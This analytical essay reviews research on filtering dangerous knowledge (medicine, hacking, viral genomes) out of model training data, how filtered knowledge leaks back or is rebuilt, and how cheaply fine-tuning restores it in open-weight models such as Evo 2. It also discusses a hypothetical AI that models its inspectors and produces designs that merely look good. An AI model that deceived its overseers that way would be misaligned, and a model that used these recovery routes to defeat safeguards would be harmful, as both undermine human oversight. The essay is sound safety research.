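Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions. Only the model trained with token removal did better than the unfiltered model, refusing health questions about twice as often with no notable rise in other refusals. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents generalized poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

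The researchers think the model learns to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than recognizing toxicity, where the words are familiar. In a further test that supports this, small models trained with token filtering could tell medical from non-medical text about as well as unfiltered ones, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but would struggle to make it allow one part and refuse another.

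### What slips through

No filter catches everything. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a 500-billion-token corpus, or 500 million tokens, concerns the forget domain. A filter that catches 99 per cent of those tokens leaves 5 million, about as much text as 50 novels. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, it removes about 5 billion harmless tokens, and only one flagged token in eleven concerns the forget domain.

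The amount of unwanted text that gets past a filter grows with the corpus. With the same proportions, a filter would miss 151 million of the 15.1 trillion tokens on which the K2 Team pretrained its largest model. That is about half as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models, though these would be spread thinly through training instead of concentrated at the end.

Models that learn more efficiently pick up more from the examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford's results are encouraging, since their filters became more effective as models grew, despite an error rate of about 11 per cent against their own labels. But their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge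 that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from a few missed examples.

They also tested how much errors matter by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels. When the classifier was already fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made the filter substantially less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes nearly all of the forget domain, along with a lot of harmless text. Large models can learn much of what they need from the remaining text, but filtering this way reduces performance in all domains.

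Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective in models of up to 521 million parameters.

Anthropic researchers tested document filtering in 2025, using classifiers to remove text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they substantially reduced the model's dangerous knowledge. Both methods need an outside classifier that recognizes the subject, and the model still learns from any text the classifier misses.

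Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, handles the missed text differently. The model also trains on the forget domain, but text labelled as part of that domain can change only a reserved group of parameters. After training, the developer deletes those parameters, ideally removing the knowledge too. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues described in 2025, is a later version of the idea. The hope is that the model will also use the reserved parameters for unlabelled text on the same subject, because they already handle that subject well. Rathi and Radford therefore describe these methods as promising when labels are unreliable. The approach could also produce two models from one training run, one with the knowledge and one without. But it works only if the knowledge stays in the reserved parameters. Filtering avoids this risk for the documents it removes,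 because the model never trains on them.

### Would a model without security knowledge write insecure code?

Computer security is harder to separate than medicine, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. The online essay *On excluding dangerous information from training* proposes leaving out material such as records of specific vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them and hacking tools. It describes this information as narrow enough to remove without making the model much less capable in other areas.

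A commenter objected that such a model would write insecure code. If people put that code on the internet without careful review, attackers could take over the machines running it. At best, the model would warn users about its limits, but users in a hurry might well ignore the warning. The commenter thought it would be safer to leave out programming altogether, since the model then couldn't produce code that only seems to work.

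The author replied that writing safe code mostly requires knowing the common mistakes and how to avoid them, and agreed that this material should probably stay in the training data. Programmers rarely need to know how an attacker would exploit a mistake. Compilers and operating systems provide many of the defences against exploitation, and programmers never see them.

This answer works well for everyday programming but less well for security work. Security auditors and attackers look for the same flaws in a program, so a filter that removes the skill of attacking may well damage the skill of auditing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists the separation of offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. The insecure-code objection can be tested by training a coding model with and without the material and comparing how often each version writes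 vulnerable code.

### Filtering in released models

Most leading developers filter some training data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, who cite reports by OpenAI, Google and Meta from 2024 and 2025. EleutherAI complained that companies did not say how they filtered, how much data they removed, or how this affected the model.

"Safety filtering" does not always aim to remove a dangerous capability. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and personal data from the training set, and it plans to add filtering for individual harms.

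Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have gone further. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes.

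Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026, is an unusually clear case among general-purpose models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. It therefore failed twice as often as that version, but it still did better than its predecessor.

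That is a much smaller effect than in the experiments with biology and medicine, where filtered models often scored near chance. Programming skill probably helps with hacking more than general biology knowledge helps with the WMDP-Bio questions. The timing of the filter may also have contributed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, built on the same base. If that base had already learned from security data, removing such data from later training would leave most of the knowledge in place.

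## How withheld knowledge can be rebuilt from what remains

A model can still learn about a withheld subject even if its data is filtered from the start of training. The filter misses some passages. Much of the text it correctly keeps relates indirectly to the subject, so the model may infer part of what is missing. A model that can learn by trial and error may also discover things that nobody has written down.

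### GPT-2's French

OpenAI's researchers discovered by accident that a model can learn some of a language from the fragments left after filtering. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how they removed non-English web pages from GPT-2's training text, then tested its French. They gave it example pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate, and its performance surprised them. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the roughly 40-gigabyte corpus. Earlier systems that learned to translate without paired sentences had typically used about 500 times as much French.

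GPT-2 translated badly, but it did better from French into English than from English into French. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, it got 5 into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution. It got 11.5 into English, which beat several systems built for translation, though the best such system scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues attributed the difference to GPT-2's very strong English. A rough grasp of the French words is enough if the model can turn them into a plausible English sentence by itself. English also shares many words with French, and no language filter would remove those.

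Fragments of the withheld material can therefore restore more of a skill than their volume suggests when the retained data already teach most of it. A model trained on data with medicine removed but biology kept is in a similar position, although Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models still scored around chance on medical exams.

### Naming a city from distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover a censored fact from hints scattered over many documents. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about five places with meaningless names, such as City 50337. A typical document gave the distance between one of these places and a single known city, such as 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances.

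No single document identified City 50337, but together they showed that it was Paris. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually rules out one of them.

The researchers fine-tuned ten models on 5,045 documents per place, then asked them which city each place was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. They also gave 57 per cent probability to the correct local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, a task that requires working out the country first.

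Results on the other four tasks varied a lot:

- After training on the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions, models could write down most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, but struggled with formulas that combined multiplication and addition.
- Models trained on single coin flips were poor at stating whether a coin came up heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Still, the probabilities they gave to the two answers correctly separated 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models by the coin they had seen.
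- On a puzzle about hidden binary values, models gave the correct values 80 per cent probability.
- They did poorly, though better than the baseline, when the data mixed two functions and gave the model no name to attach them to.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Putting up to 200 of the training documents in GPT-3.5's prompt worked worse on every task than fine-tuning it on them.

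Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this where it mattered for safety, since that would take much more complex inferences. I would add that fine-tuning only had to attach a new label to what GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including where it is and what people eat there. If a filter had removed Paris from the training data altogether, there would have been nothing to attach the label to. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) supports this reading. It found that in many such experiments, fine-tuning essentially adds one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, steering the model towards a general concept.

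Models do much worse when they have to combine separate facts about unfamiliar things. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) taught the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 the birth years of invented people, and that certain other people were born in the same year as one of them. They then asked the model for the other people's birth years. It scored 5 per cent, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. Placing the two facts side by side in the training text raised this to 6 per cent. The model was always right when both facts were in the prompt.

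Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Treutlein and colleagues used stronger models and thousands of observations that all pointed to one answer, while Hu and colleagues' model had to link two particular facts. The perfect score with both facts in the prompt is less reassuring for a developer, because a model can write out the facts it remembers and then combine them in its own context. Hu and colleagues trained their model to do roughly this, which helped when it had to recall two birth years and compare them, but not when it had to recall who shared a birth year with whom. Current models reason in writing at far greater length than Llama 2 did.

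Inference can only recover facts that follow from other facts. For example, a city's position follows from its distances to other cities. But the temperature at which a delicate laboratory procedure works may not follow from anything in a textbook, so somebody has to measure it or read it. This may be why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models stayed near chance on questions about specific papers, despite the general science left in their training data.

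### Models that know nothing after a certain date

A cutoff date is a convenient filter for testing whether a model can rebuild withheld knowledge, because we know what came afterwards. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

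Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two performed similarly on core language and number skills. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from bad scans. In a separate experiment, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Comparing Talkie with its twin therefore can't isolate the effect of missing modern knowledge.

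The cutoff also let some later knowledge through, although Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that later text gets in because a book from 1925 may carry a preface from a 1960 edition, and because library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date.

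Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured such leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, and several others. They asked each model about historical events and had a modern model judge whether the answer contained correct information beyond what the question gave. The table shows the percentage of events on which the chat versions passed.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
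|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5 | 0.0 |

A low leakage score in the last column may just mean a weak model, since the column before it shows that the models with the lowest scores could hardly recall events from their own period either. Before its chat training, talkie passed the test on only 8.8 per cent of earlier events, though it had already been trained on the same books.

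Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way their main source dated some journals and other serials. It used the year the serial began, so a volume from the 1960s could be dated before 1913.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had a harder job because the open collections of classical Chinese carry no publication dates. His first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. That method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus was almost entirely text from before 1644, with twentieth-century material scattered through it. When Liu gave the model the Qing reign names in order, up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign name.

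Liu rebuilt the corpus from 12,262 books and trained a new model of 983 million parameters, which no longer did this. In histories written after 1840, the new model's error per character, relative to a modern model's, was also 38 per cent higher for events after that year than for events up to 1820. But when Liu searched the new corpus for signs of late text that his cleaning rules had not used, he still found at least four books that seemed to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of his tests on the model had revealed this material, so developers who check a filter only by questioning the finished model could miss similar leaks.

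### Python for a reader from 1930

Levine and colleagues also tried talkie's methods on Python, a programming language that no text from 1930 could contain. They gave increasingly large models a standard set of programming problems, with a few unrelated Python functions in the prompt as examples. A model passed a problem if any of 100 attempts was correct. This measure is generous because a model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt will pass about 63 per cent of the time.

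The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best one, the model had to write a decoder for messages encoded by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt included the encoding function, and the model copied it and changed a plus sign to a minus.

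Levine and colleagues take that single correct character as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. The prompt supplied the syntax, and old books could have supplied the idea of undoing an operation.

### The relativity test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. He would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, he would call the model artificial general intelligence, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

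No model has come close to rebuilding Einstein's physics from earlier text. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on a report in *Nature*, describes how Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. Hla then described to it observations that the physics of that time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing sentences in the style of old physics that showed little grasp of how the phenomena were related.

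The near miss may reflect exposure to the idea in training. Hla notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the version he used to build his physics reasoning models had further training on physics texts from before 1905. Max Planck introduced energy quanta in December 1900, so those texts could include the idea the model was supposed to find. Hla also made a stricter series that uses only text from before 1900.

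A success on Hassabis's test would raise the same suspicion. Einstein published his full account of general relativity in 1916 in *Annalen der Physik*, a journal founded in the eighteenth century. A corpus that dated journals by their first issue, as Luo and colleagues' source did, would include the paper by mistake.

A model's failure to rebuild withheld knowledge is limited evidence that the remaining data is insufficient, because these models are so weak. On a common-sense test in Luo and colleagues' comparison, talkie scored 49.8 per cent and GPT-2 scored 48.8, and nobody would expect a model as weak as GPT-2 to discover relativity from any corpus.

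Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, sees a more basic obstacle. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of proposing them, because observations were too scarce in 1915 for anyone to extract the theory from data. An experiment that Zhang describes fits his view. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. Instead of one law of gravitation, the model produced a different wrong law for each system. Treutlein and colleagues' models, by contrast, were recovering cities and formulas they already knew.

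### Discovery by trial and reward

The claim that models learn only what is in their training data now looks weakest in mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that send each point of a space to another point by polynomial formulas. It says that if a map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, is a nonzero constant, then polynomial formulas can also undo the map. In July 2026, Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* discussed a counterexample that someone had found with Fable, an Anthropic model. It shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Mathematicians had looked for decades without success, so no training document can have contained the answer.

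One can rescue the claim by weakening it to say that the training data must contain the ingredients of a result, but not the result itself. Fable's training data presumably included plenty of algebra, and the conjecture itself. Zhang reports a similar view from Mullainathan about another 2026 result, in which AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls it real conceptual progress that introduced some small new abstractions, but adds that it still drew together ideas from the existing literature. That seems right to me, and it means that filtering a result out of the data gives little assurance that a model can't rebuild it.

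Zahavy could fairly reply that people had posed both problems, so neither result required a model to decide what was worth explaining. That hardly matters for withheld knowledge, because someone who wants to recover a missing capability knows what to ask for.

Learning by trial and reward requires a way to recognize success and some chance of achieving it. If one attempt in 10,000 works, a system will need about 10,000 attempts on average to succeed once, and training can then make success more frequent. If only one in a trillion works, the system will probably never start learning. Go suited AlphaGo Zero well because the rules determine the winner as soon as a game ends. Software is nearly as convenient, since an attack on a test machine either works or fails. A developer therefore has reason to keep hacking out of the reinforcement learning tasks as well as the training documents, as Moonshot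 did. Biology is slower because an experiment can take weeks and computers often can't determine whether a protocol would work.

The reward used in training can also introduce knowledge. Hla used reinforcement learning to make his model reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, and the version described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation. But anyone who designs such a reward today knows the physics that came later, and rewarding the modern answer passes some of that knowledge to the model. Levine and colleagues saw a model pick up style in this way. They used Claude, Anthropic's model, to judge talkie's answers during post-training, and the 7-billion-parameter version began answering in listicles.

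### Keeping a model ignorant of people

Some AI safety proposals rely on a model not knowing certain things about the people who train it. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions and reward the answers that people judge correct. The model might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to predict what a person would say, which earns the same reward. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considers whether developers could discourage the second habit by filtering out the information about humans that the model would need to make those predictions.

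Christiano himself is sceptical of the idea. Anything people make reveals something about how they think, so the model would learn something about them and could use it. The training questions also reveal how people see the world, because the model could work it out from which answers they accept. More generally, he distrusts a safety method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at inference. He prefers methods that would still work if the model understood people well, though he might return to this one if everything else failed.

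The discussion below the essay covers one way to enforce the ignorance. A second model would try to extract the hidden facts from the first model's internal activity, and training would penalize the first model whenever the second succeeded. But the second model has to recognize facts about people without learning them itself. If developers keep it weak to prevent that, the first model may be able to hide the facts from it.

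Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, make the best case I know of for trying to withhold knowledge even though it can be rebuilt. They imagine an AI system that designs a city's public transport, and people who inspect the design and like it. If the system knows a lot about transport and little about people, their approval is good evidence that the design is good. If it also has a good model of what people approve of, the design may only look good.

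An invented example shows how much this could matter. One design in ten is good, and inspectors approve every good design and 5 per cent of bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69 per cent. If knowledge of the inspectors raises the approval rate for bad designs to 50 per cent, that probability falls to 18 per cent, even though the inspectors apply the same checks.

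Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. A system that pursues the wrong goal because of a bug does more harm if it knows how to manipulate people, and an accidentally reversed sign is worse in a goal about human preferences than in one about puzzles. They acknowledge that even an abstract puzzle carries traces of its designer, and that it is hard to tell a system what people want without telling it about people. They suggest training in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video.

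Keeping a language model ignorant of human psychology seems close to hopeless, since people wrote nearly all of its training data or the data used to produce it. Models trained on old text still picked up later facts despite careful filtering by date, and knowledge of human psychology can't be filtered that way. The idea is more plausible for systems that learn from games, proteins or physical simulations. Even there, developers would have to give up some oversight, because any correction of how a system reasons also teaches it about the people correcting it.

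## What it costs to put missing knowledge back

Anyone who holds a model's parameters can train it further on the material a filter withheld. The recovery cost is the amount of further training a filtered model needs to match the performance of an unfiltered one. If the unfiltered model has loss L₀ on the forget domain, and the filtered model has loss L(n) on it after n more tokens, the recovery cost in tokens is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ L₀. Researchers also express it in training steps, arithmetic operations or dollars.

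Test scores at release are a poor guide to how much training it takes to restore missing knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) compared a model whose training data had been strictly filtered to remove a subject with one from which an unlearning method had tried to erase it. The unlearned model returned to the level of an ordinary model after training on 13 million tokens about the subject, while the filtered model needed 92 million.

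The amount of training needed to recover missing knowledge can still mislead, because a model that is worse at everything needs more training to catch up. Recovery after Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, took 92 million tokens, as many as after strict filtering, but the method also raised the model's loss on general knowledge. They therefore compared the model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to equalize general performance. In the later stages of fine-tuning, their model resisted relearning no better than a weakly filtered one. Every published recovery figure is also an upper limit, because a method nobody has tried might need less training.

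### Models of viral proteins

The most complete measurements come from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by guessing hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues used a common design, ESM-2, to train such models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each.

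The researchers tried four filters, each removing everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 per cent of the entries. The second extended this to viruses that infect any eukaryote, and the third to all viruses. The widest also removed close relatives of viral proteins found in other organisms, bringing the total removed to 4.8 per cent.

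Filtering made the models worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins, while their loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008. Widening the filter had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries raised the increase in viral-protein loss only from 0.102 to 0.161.

The damage grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. One test compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with all viruses filtered out. On non-viral proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Rathi and Radford had found the same growing gap in language models with medicine removed from their training data.

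However, the averages hide large differences between virus families. In the largest model with all viruses filtered out, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for roughly three quarters of the damage to letter prediction. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that performance on mutations dropped at all. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so filtering seems to have done harm mainly where the models would otherwise have been most capable.

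Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins. The table shows the computing needed to fully restore letter prediction after the widest filter. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the prices assume that an H100, a common AI chip, costs four dollars an hour.

| Parameters | ExaFLOPs to recover | Approximate cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
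| 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 47–79 |

Pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Undoing the filter's effect took at most about 0.4 per cent of that compute.

Recovery had few side effects. In the 650-million-parameter model, it raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. This was more than filtering had raised it, but far less than the gap in loss on viral proteins that recovery closed. After further training on laboratory measurements, the restored 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as the unfiltered one.

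Training the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements of non-viral proteins restored some of the ability to rank viral mutations. This closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33 per cent on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained behind.

These figures come from one training run per model, and the researchers scored the largest model at only four points during recovery. The figures also exclude the work of finding and preparing the sequences. Excluding it is reasonable for proteins, where most of the data is public, but in other fields this work may take the most effort.

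### Do larger models cost more to restore?

In Maiwald and colleagues' study, larger protein models needed more fine-tuning relative to their pretraining than smaller ones did, unlike the language models in Rathi and Radford's study. The researchers had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens because they improve faster with each step. But filtering had left the larger models with a wider gap to close, which outweighed their faster improvement.

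The protein result is firm for total compute but weaker for tokens. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, uses 4.1 times as many operations per token as the next largest, with 650 million. Dividing the largest model's range of 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which contains the smaller model's whole range of 4.1 to 4.6, so the largest model may have needed either more or fewer tokens. The rise up to 650 million parameters is much clearer.

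Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, but developers usually train larger models on more data. If the amount of training needed to restore missing knowledge stayed constant, it would then be a smaller share of pretraining for larger models.

### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a much larger model, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, and anyone can download its parameters. Its training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Arc Institute's announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), says the scientists also ensured that the model would not give productive answers about these viruses. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues are more careful in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They found that the model predicted the excluded genomes poorly, that its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of viral proteins,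 and that its attempts at human viral proteins were effectively random. They also warned that later training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model that guesses evenly among the four letters of DNA has a perplexity of 4, and Evo 2 scored 3.83 on human viruses held out for testing. Fine-tuning on other human viruses lowered this to 3.55. A control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria scored 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was not statistically significant.

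Fine-tuning also partly restored the model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in a virus absent from its training data, but the gain was fairly small. The model scored 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5, and a purpose-built tool scored 0.8.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing it took to restore knowledge of viruses excluded from Evo 2's training data. In two case studies, after less than one hour of fine-tuning on an H100, the model predicted an unseen viral species as well as it predicted harmless DNA, if it had been fine-tuned on species from the same genus (a group of closely related species). Fine-tuning on species from other genera helped slightly in one case and not at all in the other, even after much longer training. For predictions of mutation effects, about 29 hours of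 fine-tuning raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without the exclusion. Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2's internal activity contained some of the relevant signal before fine-tuning.

Nobody trained a version of Evo 2 with the viruses left in, so it is unknown how much more training the filtered model would need to match one. These experiments show how much the model gained, but not how much of the original loss it recovered.

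The expertise needed has fallen too. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that an AI engineer with no background in biology reproduced the main result of Black and colleagues in a weekend, with a coding agent's help, for about $760. The improvement on unseen viruses was again not statistically significant. The engineer also had access to published training code that Black and colleagues had lacked. Righetti and colleagues consider the resulting risk low because other public models already do better at such tasks. Hanke and the public health researcher Thomas Inglesby, quoted in Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, still call the ease and extent of such a reversal "open questions".

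### Zero information, one step away

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that even a perfect filter does not guarantee that a model will resist attempts to put the missing knowledge back.

If a developer excludes a sample of harmful documents and trains only on material drawn independently of it, the trained parameters contain no information about that sample, so knowing the parameters would not help anyone guess what it contained. But this doesn't determine how quickly the model could learn the sample later. Neither a Spanish speaker nor an English speaker who has never seen Italian knows anything about a particular Italian book, but the Spanish speaker will probably learn to read it sooner.

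Rosati and colleagues give a simple example in which the input X is either +1 or −1 and the right answer is X itself. The model outputs aX, where a is its only parameter, and the developer releases it with a = 0. Its output is always zero, which gives no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0, so a single training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and the loss to zero.

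Suppose the model now outputs abX, with two parameters. It again outputs zero if a = 0 and b = 1, or if both are zero. From the first setting, one training step gives a = 1 and b = 1, which is perfect. From the second, both slopes are zero, so training never changes the parameters. Only the first release recovers, even though the two behave identically and contain the same information.

A guarantee of slow recovery therefore cannot rest on information content alone. It would also need a limit on how much progress an attacker's training can make in each step, and Rosati and colleagues leave open how to establish such a limit. Filtering can still slow recovery in practice, for example by leaving the model with a higher initial loss.

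Rosati and colleagues also found that the advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model over the unfiltered one could disappear. They tested this with three runs of 293 updates each on a single benchmark, WMDP-Bio, which is far less fine-tuning than O'Brien and colleagues used in their own attacks. At one point Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no resistance, which is more than three short runs can support, but elsewhere they limit the conclusion to those runs.

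### Training against the removed documents

A developer can use some of the excluded documents as negative examples. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and trained normally on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most strongly medical of the removed documents, which made the model less likely to produce that text.

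The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles. The unlearning method started from the filtered model.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
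| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovering the missing knowledge took just over 20 times as much effort after suppression as after filtering alone, while general loss barely increased. Suppression also made the model worse at biology, but only slightly more than filtering alone did.

The ratio is impressive, but the absolute numbers are tiny. Two million tokens is 0.01 per cent of the tokens used to pretrain the model, and fine-tuning on that many would cost about four cents at the prices used for the protein models.

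The advantage was also smaller on medical questions than on medical articles. By the end of the longest attacks, the suppressed models did no worse on the questions than models with token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and changed some settings at the largest size, so the growth from 3 times to 20 times is a promising trend that may not hold generally.

A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi illustrates Rosati and colleagues' point with real language models. They normally kept separate running statistics in the training algorithm for ordinary and reversed steps. Sharing the statistics in a 113-million-parameter model made the suppression look far stronger at release, with medical loss up by 13.83 instead of 0.75. Almost all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the knowledge was slightly easier to restore than with separate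 statistics.

In the filtering column, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million, while pretraining data grew ninefold. It therefore fell steeply as a share of pretraining, in line with Rathi and Radford's result. In the protein models, however, the number of tokens needed rose with model size up to 650 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi's experiments do not explain this difference, and a developer cannot safely use the number of tokens one kind of model needs to predict how many another will need.

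### Whom a cost stops

The difficulty of restoring filtered knowledge matters most when a developer releases a model's parameters or somebody steals them. Restoring it then takes data, computing power and skill. Nobody will put more effort into restoring a filtered model than into using another tool that does the same job, so filtering a new model protects very little if a public model already has the capability.

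The measured cost of $80 would not deter anyone with a serious purpose who already has the removed data, and even a twentyfold increase would bring it only to $1,600. Filtering still helps against users who never retrain the model, and against harmless fine-tuning that accidentally restores the knowledge.

An attacker who lacks the data and has to recreate it could spend far more on that than on computing. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about a million dollars to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work, worth about $12 billion.

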